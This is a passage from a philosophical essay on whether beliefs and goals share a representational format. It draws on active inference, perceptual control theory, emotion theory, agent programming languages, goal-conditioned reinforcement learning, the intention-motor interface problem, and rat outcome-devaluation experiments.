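Active inference leads to a similar conclusion without appealing to reasons or goodness. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains the theory before criticising it. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and registers an error when the input is different. It can remove the error by revising the prediction or by moving the body until the prediction comes true. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry.

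Some of the theory's supporters, including Van de Cruys, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, hold that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions" (quoted by Yon and colleagues). *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review of such models, uses "goals" as shorthand for prior beliefs about the outcomes that people realistically expect, or hope, to reach.

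In the mathematics, an agent's preferences take the form of a probability distribution over what it might observe. Suppose the carpenter's preferred distribution, P, gives "flush" a probability of 0.9 and "protruding" a probability of 0.1. For each policy π that she could follow, she also has a predicted distribution, Q, over the same observations *o*. She chooses the policy whose predictions diverge least from P:

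D(π) = Σ Q(*o* | π) ln [Q(*o* | π) / P(*o*)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding the results for all the observations. Full models include a further term that favours informative observations, but this term makes no difference if she can see the nail clearly. For hammering, the sum is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04.

| Policy | Predicted chance of "flush" | Predicted chance of "protruding" | Divergence from P |
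|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hammering | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Leave the nail alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |

So she hammers. The formula never mentions desire, only two sets of probabilities and the distance between them.

But P is a strange sort of prediction. Suppose the carpenter could borrow a machine that always gets nails flush. Its divergence from P is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, which is worse than the hammer's 0.04. By this measure she should prefer the hammer, which fails a fifth of the time, because its results are closer to 90 per cent flush. To avoid this, a modeller can set the preferred probability of "flush" at 0.999. The machine's divergence is then 0.001 and the hammer's is 0.88. The preferred probability has to be close to 1 because she wants every nail flush, even if she knows that a fifth of her nails will stick out.

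### The dark room

If, as one theory holds, the brain's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, people should like dark, silent rooms, because someone sitting in one could predict darkness and silence and always be right. In a short letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) thinks this problem creates an important dilemma for the theory.

Supporters usually answer that people start out with some predictions they don't easily give up, such as that they will have enough to eat and drink. After a few hours in the dark room, these predictions start to fail. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) call the predictions that take priority over others "first priors", and use them to explain how a system of predictions can motivate a person to act.

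This explains why nobody stays in the room, but it doesn't settle which predictions have priority. A prisoner may be certain that dinner will be cold and still want it hot. Defenders of the theory can say that she has both an accurate forecast of cold food and a prediction of hot food that resists revision. They then have to explain why the prediction of hot food is the one that resists revision, and the obvious explanation is that she wants hot food.

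Inborn predictions also can't account for everything that people want. Yon and colleagues report the criticism that the brain would need an implausible number of inborn predictions, or implausibly specific ones. A child who has just learned what a giraffe is can want one for her birthday, but evolution can't have led her to expect one. The theory must explain how a new prediction gets priority as soon as she has the idea, and it can't do so by appealing to past experience of giraffes.

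### One hand in two places

Yon and colleagues' main objection concerns ordinary movements. Suppose a man's hand is at his side and he wants to pick up a mug. According to active inference, his brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and his reflexes make this come true. For this to work, the brain has to give more weight to the prediction than to the signals from his arm, which show that the prediction is false. In the theory, this weight is called *precision*. Precision is zero-sum, because giving more to the prediction means giving less to the evidence against it.

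But people do keep track of their hands while they move them, and if something unexpected disturbs a reach, they correct it on the way. A single state can't represent the man's hand as both at his side and on the mug. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) discusses this objection as it applies to speech. A speaker has to monitor where her tongue is while she moves it to where the next sound requires it, and a single prediction doesn't seem able to do both.

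Yon and colleagues also mention drug addiction, in which some people expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can have strong urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. Either group is difficult to describe without distinguishing what people expect from what they feel driven to do. Yon and colleagues allow that this distinction may be absent at some levels of the nervous system, but they deny that it is absent at every level.

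### What the word "belief" means in the formula

These objections count against the claim that a single prediction is both a belief and a goal, but they don't refute the mathematics, which can represent beliefs and goals separately. For example, the carpenter's table contains her predictions of what each policy would lead to and compares them with a preferred distribution, which doesn't predict the results of any policy.

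Much of the dispute comes from using "belief" in two senses. *Learned uncertainty*, an article about anxiety, explains that "beliefs" in this theory correspond to probability distributions over states of the world that the person's internal representations encode. The preferred distribution can count as a belief in that sense, but not in the everyday sense, because the carpenter uses it like Anscombe's shopping list and not like the detective's record.

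The difference should show in how she learns. If her hammer keeps slipping, she should lower her predicted chance of success from 0.8 to perhaps 0.6. But she has no reason to lower the preferred 0.9, and doing so would mean giving up some of her goal, not just correcting a mistake. So active inference can put goals and beliefs in a common format and still need to use them differently, which is very close to Castelfranchi's view.

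Recent supporters disagree about whether to keep the distinction between beliefs and desires. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026), a commentary on the theory, treats beliefs and preferences as two dimensions of meaning that its models capture. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues that the distinction is unnecessary. He defines desire as a series of inferences, from a general one about how the agent's feelings are changing to one about how much precision to give each policy in the present situation.

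Krupnik may be right that desires consist of inferences, but the inferences he describes set how strongly the carpenter favours one policy over another. Her belief that the nail is 5 mm too high doesn't do that by itself, because a carpenter who wanted to hang a picture on the nail could have the same belief and not hammer.

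## Whether comparison requires a shared format

Theorists who turn goals into beliefs about reasons, or into predictions, still need something that compares the nail a carpenter sees with the nail she wants. Castelfranchi needs it too, and his case for a shared format in *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* rests on it. In full, the argument might go like this:

1. To evaluate the world, an agent must detect whether what she believes matches what she wants.
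2. She can detect this only if her belief and her goal are comparable.
3. Therefore her beliefs and her goals share a format.

The conclusion follows only if nothing can compare representations in different formats. The police officer seems to do this when she compares a photograph with a written description, but she has eyes, a language and years of practice. It is less obvious what a simple brain mechanism would need to make such a comparison.

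### Subtracting one height from another

The simplest comparator does subtraction. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes a control loop in which the comparator receives a signal from the senses and a *reference signal*, which sets the value that the sensed quantity should have. He says that another name for a natural reference signal is "purpose". The comparator's output is the error:

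error = reference − perception

For the carpenter, both values are heights of the nail's head above the wood, and her reference is 0 mm. Suppose each blow removes 60 per cent of the gap she sees, and she cannot see a gap smaller than 0.2 mm.

| Actual height | Perceived height | Error | Next blow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 5 mm | −5 mm | Drives it down 3 mm |
| 2 mm | 2 mm | −2 mm | Drives it down 1.2 mm |
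| 0.8 mm | 0.8 mm | −0.8 mm | Drives it down 0.48 mm |
| 0.32 mm | 0.32 mm | −0.32 mm | Drives it down 0.19 mm |
| 0.13 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm | None |

The minus sign means that the head has to go down, and a plus sign would mean that it had to come up.

The loop stops when the nail height the carpenter *perceives* matches the reference. Powers insists that control systems control their inputs, not their outputs, so if her eyesight is poor, the error can reach 0 while the nail still sticks out.

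Powers applies the same subtraction to an animal that presses a lever for food. Suppose that it gets one pellet for every *n* presses, that it keeps its supply at a preferred rate *r*, and that the experimenter also drops free pellets into the dish at a rate *d*. The loop then predicts:

presses per minute = *n*(*r* − *d*)

If *r* is 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, the animal should press 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, it should press 40 times a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses but one free pellet arrives every minute, it should press 10 times a minute, and if two free pellets arrive, it should stop. Powers reports that animals do work faster when food takes more presses and slow down when they get some of it free.

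The subtraction makes sense because *r* and *d* are both rates of pellets. The loop also uses *n* to convert missing pellets into presses, but only after the comparison. So Castelfranchi is right about Powers's comparator, whose two inputs have to be values of the same quantity. This is limited support for his view, because many of the goals that interest him aren't quantities.

### A goal in words

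Suppose the foreman says "I want that nail flush", and the carpenter stores her goal as the sentence "the nail is flush". She sees that the head is 5 mm above the wood. She can't subtract 5 mm from a sentence, so the loop needs an extra part.

One possibility is a device that turns the sentence into a number. It would read "flush" as 0 mm and pass this to the comparator, which would then work as before. People seem to be able to do something similar. In Powers's experiments, a person moves a stick to control the height of a bar on a screen. Powers points out that the person could hold the bar at any height, so the experimenter has to explain or demonstrate where to keep it. When the experimenter explains it, the verbal instruction leads to an inner reference for a position.

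The extra part could also turn the number into a sentence, either "the nail is flush" for any height under 0.2 mm or "the nail is sticking out" for anything higher. The comparator would then check whether that sentence matched the goal. But the carpenter would lose the size of the gap, which she uses to judge how hard to hit.

Either device would let her compare a goal in one format with a perception in another. A defender of the shared format can correctly reply that each device first puts both into the same format. But this shows only that one of them has to be converted whenever the agent makes a comparison, and the argument was supposed to show that beliefs and goals are already the same kind of representation.

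A shared format isn't enough for comparison either. Suppose the carpenter believes "the head is level with the wood" and wants "the nail is flush". Both are English sentences, and the belief satisfies the goal, but a device that compared them letter by letter would report a mismatch. Two photographs of the same nail from different angles would also differ at almost every point. Conversely, "the head is 5 mm above the wood" conflicts with "the nail is flush", but the form of the sentences doesn't show this, and she has to know that a flush nail doesn't stick out 5 mm.

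Sometimes two things can match without having the same form, even at the moment of comparison. A lock detects whether a key fits, but its pins aren't shaped like the key. A deep cut in the key needs a long pin, and a shallow cut a short one. The lock works because each pattern of cuts corresponds to one pattern of pins. A belief might similarly fit a goal without resembling it, as long as the two corresponded reliably.

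The carpenter also has to find the right belief to compare with her goal among thousands, most of which have nothing to do with the nail. Castelfranchi suggests that a representation is directly *pertinent* to a goal if the two are partly about the same objects. For a sentence, he counts the subject matter of its parts, so "John eats bread" is about John, bread and eating. For an image, he counts its visible parts and how they are arranged. Other beliefs can be pertinent indirectly, if the agent can infer something about the goal's objects from them. An agent can probably infer something about John from the fact that his dog has fleas, but much less from the fact that a dog his dog met in a garden has them.

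This proposal is useful, but it creates a difficulty for Castelfranchi's argument. If the carpenter's goal is a sentence and her belief is an image, they are about the same nail only if something in her connects the word "nail" with a grey disc in the image. Castelfranchi allows both formats, so his theory already needs links between them. Those links could also do much of the matching between goals and beliefs.

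### What a match produces

A match or mismatch can affect how people feel as well as what they do. Reisenzein (2012), in *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?*, proposes that people have two inborn comparators that work constantly and unconsciously. One compares each new belief with existing desires, and the other compares it with existing beliefs. When they detect a match (*p* and *p*) or a mismatch (*p* and not-*p*), they send out signals that people experience as feelings, such as pleasure or surprise.

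Reisenzein and other supporters of the belief-desire theory of emotion can define many emotions by a person's desires and beliefs about an event, such as a board splitting.

| Emotion | She wants | She believed until now | She now believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | *p* | | *p* |
| Unhappiness | not-*p* | | *p* |
| Hope | *p* | | Uncertain about *p* |
| Fear | not-*p* | | Uncertain about *p* |
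| Surprise | | not-*p* | *p* |
| Disappointment | *p* | *p* | not-*p* |
| Relief | not-*p* | *p* | not-*p* |

Suppose the carpenter drives a thick nail near the end of a board and is sure the wood will split, but it doesn't. Her new belief matches her desire, which produces pleasure, and contradicts her old belief, which produces surprise. Reisenzein thinks relief is a combination of these feelings.

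Castelfranchi's expectations also combine a belief with a goal. An expectation is *positive* if the agent wants what she believes will happen and *negative* if she wants the opposite. The carpenter therefore has a negative expectation about the board before she hits the nail. Castelfranchi treats the strength of the belief and the value of the goal as quantities, so two people can expect the same event but differ in how sure they are of it and how much it matters to them.

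The old belief affects how people evaluate an outcome even when the goal doesn't change. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2014), in *Expectancy & Emotion*, hold that people judge whether an outcome is a gain or a loss by comparing it with what they expected. If the carpenter gets 400 euros for a job, she will probably be pleased if she expected 300 and annoyed if she expected 500, although she wants money equally in both cases. So people evaluate the world only partly by comparing beliefs with goals, and the first premise needs to allow for that.

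An account of how goals are compared with beliefs also needs to allow for goals that are too vague to match any belief directly. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2000), in *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction*, describe values as typically indefinite and impossible to falsify. A carpenter who values good workmanship can't just look for a belief with the same content. She first has to decide what good workmanship requires here, perhaps that the nails are flush and the joints are tight, before she can compare those requirements with what she believes about her work.

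Reisenzein and Castelfranchi disagree about the format of the comparators' inputs. Reisenzein thinks that these emotions require beliefs and desires in a language of thought. Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli told him that this was too restrictive. If Reisenzein is right, matching is fairly easy, because the comparator only has to check whether one sentence is the same as another or its negation. Matching is harder on Castelfranchi's more liberal view, because if some beliefs are images and some goals are sentences, a shared format can't explain how they match.

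In Reisenzein's theory, the comparators receive sentences but produce signals in a different format, more like sensations. Other parts of the mind can use these signals, for instance to shift attention or to change beliefs and desires. So even in a theory where beliefs and desires share a format, the mind has to pass information between formats.

The two sides also disagree about what an emotion is. Castelfranchi and Miceli think that belief, desire and feeling fuse into a new whole, as three lines can form a triangle. Reisenzein thinks the emotion is only the feeling. He argues that the fusion view has trouble explaining how long emotions last. The carpenter stops believing that the board will split as soon as she sees that it hasn't, but her relief continues, which is odd if that belief is part of the relief. Both accounts require beliefs to be compared with desires, so the comparison claim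 doesn't depend on which account is right.

### Two stores in one program

Software agents that compare beliefs with goals show which arrangements can work. A clear example is GOAL, a programming language that Koen Hindriks and colleagues introduced in 2000. A GOAL agent has one store of sentences that it believes and another of sentences that it wants to be true, both written in the same logical language. A goal stays open until the agent's beliefs imply that it has been achieved.

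Suppose such an agent has the goal "nail 1 is flush and nail 2 is flush", and believes that nail 1 is flush. Later versions of the language can distinguish the part of the goal that is still open from the part the agent believes it has achieved. The agent works on nail 2, and its program can include a rule against disturbing nail 1. When the agent believes that both nails are flush, it deletes the whole goal.

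In GOAL, a belief closes a goal if it implies the goal, even when the two sentences differ. For example, if the agent believes that every nail in the board is flush, this closes its goal that nail 2 be flush. GOAL's comparisons therefore need rules of inference as well as a common language. An agent with no belief about whether a nail is flush also treats its goal for that nail as open, so it may work on a nail that is already flush.

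A common language for beliefs and goals suits GOAL, but its designers chose that language, so its success isn't evidence that people have one. *DiPRA* (2009), which describes an agent with beliefs, plans and goals, acknowledges that the agent's beliefs and the conditions of its goals share a format "for the sake of simplicity".

The agent is a simulated thief that has to find a treasure and avoid guards in a house with 19 rooms on two floors. Its beliefs and goals use fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can be true to a degree. As "room 11 is close" becomes truer, the goal of going to room 11 becomes more satisfied. The thief can therefore tell how far it is from its goal, not just whether it has reached it, which avoids one drawback of putting the carpenter's goal into words.

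The thief also has a lower layer of routines for actions such as passing through doors and escaping from guards, which uses a different format. The thief comes to believe "the door is open" when its routine for passing through doors is accurately predicting its sensory input. It can also form this belief from a distance, by simulating a walk through the door and checking whether the simulation succeeds. *DiPRA* states that the two layers cooperate because beliefs are connected to routines in these ways, not because the layers share a uniform format.

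*DiPRA* notes that different formats can make communication between layers difficult and slow, and many earlier robots used fuzzy logic in both layers to avoid this. But the thief needs both kinds of link. Its beliefs can be matched with its goals because they share a format, and they reflect what its routines are doing through connections that don't require a shared format.

### Learning where a state counts as a goal

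Programmers had to write the sentences for agents like these by hand. In another line of research, *goal-conditioned learning*, a learning system receives its goal as an input. Leslie Kaelbling described an early version in 1993. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate V(*s*, *g*), the value of being in state *s* when the goal is *g*. The rat's table of values had no place for a goal, so the rat would have had to learn a new table if it had wanted something else. A goal-conditioned system can use what it has learned about one goal to pursue another.

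Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) how such a system can learn from failure. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to push an object to a target. The state is a long list of numbers, including the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. The goal is only three numbers, which give a place for the object. The two therefore aren't directly comparable, and the researchers supply a function *m* that turns any state into the goal which that state would satisfy. Here it simply picks out the object's position. The arm has succeeded if:

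distance between *m*(*s*) and *g* ≤ a set tolerance

Suppose the arm tries to push the object to A, but the object ends up at B. The program stores the attempt twice, once as a failure to reach A and once as if B had been the goal. The second version counts as a success, so the program can learn from it how to get objects to B.

This is a literal example of Castelfranchi's claim that one representation can have two uses. The position B first records where the object is and then serves as a goal. But the program can use B both ways only because *m* has already extracted it from a much longer description of the state. The arm's states and goals must be mapped into a common space to be compared, here the space of possible positions, but they can have different formats before that.

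In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, people chose the common space. Later systems learned one. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, contains one network for pictures and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on 400 million pictures with captions, so that the numbers for a picture would be close to those for its own caption and far from those for other captions. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP in 2023 to train a simulated human figure. The goal was a short description in words, such as a humanoid robot kneeling, and the reward depended on how closely a picture of the figure matched it. In its simplest form:

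reward = similarity of *f*(picture) and *h*(sentence)

Here *f* and *h* are the two networks. The figure learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, although nobody had written a rule for what kneeling looks like in a picture.

So a mechanism without a little person inside it can compare a goal in words with a state in a picture. CLIP's comparison was fairly crude. It was poor at details such as counting objects, and it would probably have struggled to tell a flush nail from one that stuck out by 1 mm. Newer models process pictures and text in a single network and can answer detailed questions about whether they agree. This combines the two formats more thoroughly, but the picture and the sentence still start out in different formats.

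In people, the common space may be partly ready before any comparison. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* proposes that an agent's representation of its situation separates what matters to its goals from what doesn't. On this view, a carpenter who wants flush nails already sees each nail as flush or sticking out, rather than measuring it neutrally and then relating the result to her goal. This would make matching easier and explain why someone with a different goal might not notice the same nails at all. It suggests that beliefs and goals develop together, but this could happen in a common code or in two codes that the brain keeps aligned.

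### The light tap

Ordinary movement is the hardest test of the matching argument. Suppose the carpenter intends to finish the nail with a light tap. She can reason from this intention and conclude, for instance, that she should use the small hammer. To move her arm, she also needs a *motor representation*, which stands for an outcome, such as the hammer meeting the nail softly, and sets off the processes that work out her movements. If she intended a light tap but her motor representation was for a full swing, she would dent the board.

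A person's intentions and motor representations rarely conflict. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014), Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia asked why. They thought that the two have different formats, so inferring one from the other couldn't explain why they agree. Philosophers call the problem of explaining this agreement the *interface problem*.

In *motor representation in goal ascription*, Sinigaglia and Butterfill say that two outcomes match in a context if one would normally cause or constitute the other, at least in part. Two states can therefore agree without having the same content. The hammer landing softly matches the nail being flush, because it helps to make the nail flush. This definition is about what happens in the world, so it applies whatever format each representation has. It is also looser than the match between *p* and *p* that Reisenzein's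 comparators test for.

The lecture slides *Motor Representations Aren't Intentions* set out evidence that the formats differ. In one task, people look at a rotated picture of a hand and judge whether it is a left or a right hand. They do worse when the position would be awkward for a real hand, but they don't show this effect in a similar task with rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that impairs motor representation, can do both tasks and show no difference between them. Because both groups see the same pictures and answer the same questions, the slides conclude that the usual difference probably comes from the format of the representations and not their content.

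The conclusion is plausible but not certain. Someone with ALS might treat the hand as an unfamiliar shape, while other people treat it as a hand they could move. In that case the contents would differ as well. The general method is also indirect, since it infers a format from how quickly or accurately people perform.

The slides use a further argument to show that motor representations aren't intentions:

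1. Only representations with a common format can be combined in an inference.
2. A person can combine any two of her intentions in practical reasoning.
3. Some intentions are propositional, such as the intention to visit a certain research centre.
4. Therefore all intentions are propositional.
5. No motor representations are propositional.
6. Therefore no motor representations are intentions.

Élisabeth Pacherie and Chiara Brozzo have defended the opposite view, that some motor representations are intentions. They have reason to question the second premise, that all intentions can take part in reasoning. The carpenter can easily combine an intention to finish by noon with an intention to buy more nails. It is less clear that she can reason with the motor representation that controls the angle of her wrist, which may be an intention on their view.

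The first premise is about inference, but one of the examples in the slides is about comparison. If someone tells you the way to a station and then shows you a route on a map, you have to translate the directions, the map or both to judge whether the routes are the same. The example supports the idea that comparison across formats takes work, but it depends on people being able to do that work, which is incompatible with the matching argument.

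### A motor code for watching

Even if motor representations have a format of their own, there is evidence that goals are not the only mental states that use it. If they were, the shared-format thesis would be false. According to Sinigaglia and Butterfill, people also form motor representations when they watch somebody else act. Someone who sees a hand start to reach may look ahead to the object it is going to grasp, and is less likely to do so if researchers temporarily interfere with their motor abilities.

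The same kind of representation then has two uses. When the carpenter's own hammer swing doesn't go as predicted, she corrects her movement to fit the represented outcome. When she is watching her apprentice and his swing doesn't go as predicted, she revises her representation of what he is trying to do. This is the difference between Anscombe's shopper and detective, but in a motor code. Sinigaglia and Butterfill accordingly say that a representation has a direction of fit only relative to the system using it.

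Motor representations can affect judgements too. Sinigaglia and Butterfill describe a study in which people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, had to identify actions from their sounds. People whose limbs were affected had trouble recognising hand actions, such as cutting paper, while those whose mouth and face were affected had trouble recognising mouth actions, such as drinking through a straw. Neither group had general trouble recognising sounds.

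Sinigaglia and Butterfill hold that no inference can combine a motor representation with a judgement. They suggest that the motor representation instead changes how the observer experiences the action, and that this experience gives her a reason for her judgement. If they are right, experience connects two states that can't be used in the same inference. The matching argument leaves out this possibility.

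### Translation, association or a common code

Some answers to the interface problem involve translation. Some process would have to turn the carpenter's intention to tap lightly into a suitable motor representation, but these answers don't explain how. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggested avoiding translation by having an intention refer to an action by pointing to a motor representation of it, as people do when they say "hit it like *that*". But the carpenter's intention still has to point to the motor representation of the light tap and not the full swing, so something must already connect her intention with the right representation.

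In *Intentions and Motor Representations* (2017), Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie propose an intermediate step between intentions and motor representations. They think a person who has learned an action has a *motor schema* for it, an outline that leaves details such as force and direction open. She also has an *executable* concept of the action, which is linked to the schema. Someone who has only read about carpentry might have the concept of a light tap, but it wouldn't be executable. When the carpenter decides to tap the nail, her concept activates the schema, and what she sees helps fill in the details.

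This makes the translation much smaller, because the intention only has to select an outline, not specify the movement. It also explains why practice matters. The remaining step, from the concept to the schema, still crosses between formats, but it seems learning could establish it.

Daniel Burnston relies more heavily on association in *Interface Problems in the Explanation of Action* (2017). He argues that other answers give intentions too large a role by trying to explain how an intention determines what the motor system does. In his view, an intention only biases the motor system towards certain kinds of action, and the motor system determines the rest. This account fits the experienced driver who brakes at a red light, but it fits less well when someone follows an instruction for the first time. If the foreman told the carpenter to tap the nail three times with the handle of a screwdriver,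 she could probably do it straight away, although she has never associated that intention with those movements. Burnston could say that she combines several old associations, but he would then need to explain how she combines them in the right order.

Other philosophers deny that intentions always differ in format from motor representations. Joshua Shepherd argues in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (2019) that some intentions have contents in a motor format, which lets them control skilled movement as well as take part in practical thinking. Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani argue in *Solving the Interface Problem Without Translation* (2019) that the action concepts in an intention are in a motor format. On their view, when the carpenter intends to tap the nail, her concept of tapping is already in the format her motor system uses, so she doesn't have to translate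 it.

Their proposal works best for simple physical actions. Suppose the carpenter intends to tap the nail before noon because the foreman asked her to. Her concepts of noon and the foreman's request don't seem to have a motor format. If only her concept of tapping does, her intention has parts in different formats. Something must still connect those parts, so the gap between intentions and movements reappears within the intention.

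Castelfranchi's own theory has the same gap. He allows an intention to be in any code, but holds that the lower structures that carry it out use sensory-motor images and schemes. One of his examples is the intention to be in Naples tomorrow, with its plan of buying a ticket and taking the train. A person can hardly have a motor representation of being in Naples tomorrow, so he too needs something to connect the two codes. The claim that beliefs and goals have the same format can't provide it, because the connection he needs is between an intention and the structures that carry it out, not between a belief and a goal.

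### One format or a common space

No answer to the interface problem is fully satisfactory, but the problem itself counts against the matching argument, because people's movements do agree with their intentions. If intentions and motor representations have different formats, then states can agree without sharing a format. If the formats are partly the same, the agreement still depends on links to the parts that differ.

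A weaker conclusion does follow from the first two premises. If an agent compares a belief with a goal, some process must let a difference between them affect what happens next. Usually this means mapping both into a common space, such as the heights in Powers's loop, the positions in the robot's task or CLIP's lists of numbers. The mapping has to preserve the differences that matter to the goal. If it gave the same value to a flush nail and one that stuck out by 5 mm, the comparison would give the carpenter no reason to pick up her hammer.

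Castelfranchi could answer that a common space *is* a shared format. When the robot compares the object's position with its target, both are lists of three numbers, one serving as a record and the other as a goal. This does support part of his thesis, since beliefs and goals share at least one format wherever an agent compares them in a common space. But some goals could be stored in a format that beliefs can't have, and be converted only when the agent needs to compare them. The shared-format thesis is false if there are any such formats, and the need for comparison doesn't rule them out.

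The idea that minds compare things in a common space gets some further support from the fact that it requires fewer links. Suppose a mind uses words, pictures, quantities and movements. It would need six links to connect every pair directly, but only four to connect each format to a common space. With ten formats, it would need 45 direct links, or ten to a common space. So a mind that often makes new comparisons has a good reason to use a common space, and perhaps to keep many of its beliefs and goals there permanently. Like the argument about the child and the giraffe, this applies mainly to goals that people can put into words. The brain has to compare the goal of a finger movement only with signals from the finger and a few other sources, so a single dedicated link might be enough.

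## What experiments on animals and people show

Philosophical arguments about what comparison requires don't by themselves settle whether animals and people store representations of the results they want, or in what form. Experiments with rats test whether a represented result controls an animal's behavior. Recordings from singing finches test whether a brain compares performance with a stored target. Brain scans of people searching for something bear on whether a target has the same format as a perception.

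### Food that makes a rat ill

Pressing a lever for pellets doesn't show that a rat wants them, because a rat that stored only a value for each action would press just as hard. Making the pellets disgusting while the rat is away from the lever should reveal the difference. A rat that presses in order to get a pellet should press less as soon as it returns, while a rat with only stored values should keep pressing until it has tasted a disgusting pellet after a press and lowered the value of pressing.

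Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran this test. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. Then they made the experimental group averse to the food it had earned and the control group averse to the free food. They created the aversion by letting the rats eat the food and injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Finally, they put the rats back with the lever but delivered no food. Psychologists call this an *extinction test*, and it prevents the rats from learning during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty.

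The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they earned pressed less than the controls. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. In one of their two experiments, the rats had received both foods in every training session, so a general dislike of the place should have affected both groups.

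This is good evidence that a represented outcome can control a rat's behaviour. The rat's past presses had all been rewarded, and nothing had happened at the lever to weaken the habit of pressing. The rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. Skinner's explanation of behaviour by its past consequences doesn't predict the result. According to *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021), Heyes and Dickinson later defined behaviour as goal-directed only if the animal knows what its action leads to and wants that result.

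The rat's knowledge and its desire must therefore be about the same food, but they could still be in different formats. Later experiments suggest that knowledge and desire don't combine automatically. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill once. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. It seems they had to taste it again to learn that it was now unpleasant. Robert Rescorla questioned this, because the rats in his experiments pressed less even without a second taste.

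Balleine and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by training 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They made half of the rats ill immediately after a session with sugar, and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off it. In the extinction test, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action, the one just before the reward, less often, but performed the first just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again also performed the first action less often.

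The illness affected the rats' later action at once, but their earlier action didn't change until they had tasted the sugar. This is hard to reconcile with the view that an animal's goals follow directly from its beliefs about what is good or bad for it. It fits Castelfranchi's distinction between reasoned and felt value rather well. A belief that sugar leads to illness might give a rat a reason to avoid it, but the earlier action seems to depend on how the sugar feels to the rat.

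### The same press without the goal

After long training, rats can lose this sensitivity and often go on pressing for a food that they would refuse to eat. Psychologists call this a *habit* and usually explain it by a direct link between a situation and a response. Habitual pressing still gets the rat food on an ordinary day, but the food's value to the rat is not the reason it presses.

Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn a pellet only while a 30-second tone was on, and earned one in about half of the tones. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, so pressing had not become a habit. About 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when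 rats can press throughout a session. Pressing also became a habit in another group that could earn a pellet in every tone. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. However, when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, habits developed whether or not the reward was predictable.

Other results also count against a simple shift from goals to habits.

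- Dickinson argued that habits develop when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much it gets, rather than from the amount of training as such.
- Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats according to the number of times they pressed, which preserves that connection. Control by the goal appeared to grow with training.
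- The rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* ignored a change in the food's value after two or eight sessions, responded to it after 16 and ignored it again after 31.

The last result suggests that an animal's behaviour can start out independent of a goal, come under the goal's control and then become independent of it again.

An animal that has formed a habit can still represent its goal. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press for chocolate or vanilla milkshake. After the same early training, some mice had two days on the final schedule and others had seven. Before a test, the researchers let each mouse drink as much as it liked of one flavour. Among the 27 mice, those with short training pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour they worked for, but those with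 long training didn't. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that supports habits, the mice with long training became sensitive to the flavour again. These mice must still have had some representation of what the lever produced, even though it no longer controlled their pressing.

These findings support Castelfranchi's warning that much apparently purposeful behaviour isn't goal-driven. But they don't show that a rat with a habit expects nothing. If one of Castelfranchi's anticipatory classifiers controls its behaviour, the rat might expect a pellet each time it presses, and press whether or not it wants one. The devaluation test shows only that the pellet's current value isn't controlling the rat's behaviour.

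### Trying to give people habits

Experiments have had mixed results on whether overtraining produces habits in people, as it appears to in rats. In a study of 31 people, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that those who had pressed keys for snacks on three days, rather than one, kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) described five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining.

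In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals when warning signals appeared. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the equipment and told the student that no more shocks would come there. A student with a strong habit should still have pressed the pedal for that wrist when its signal appeared. On average, responses to that signal fell by 74 per cent, while responses to the signal for the connected wrist fell by 2 per cent. The students with more practice weren't significantly worse at stopping.

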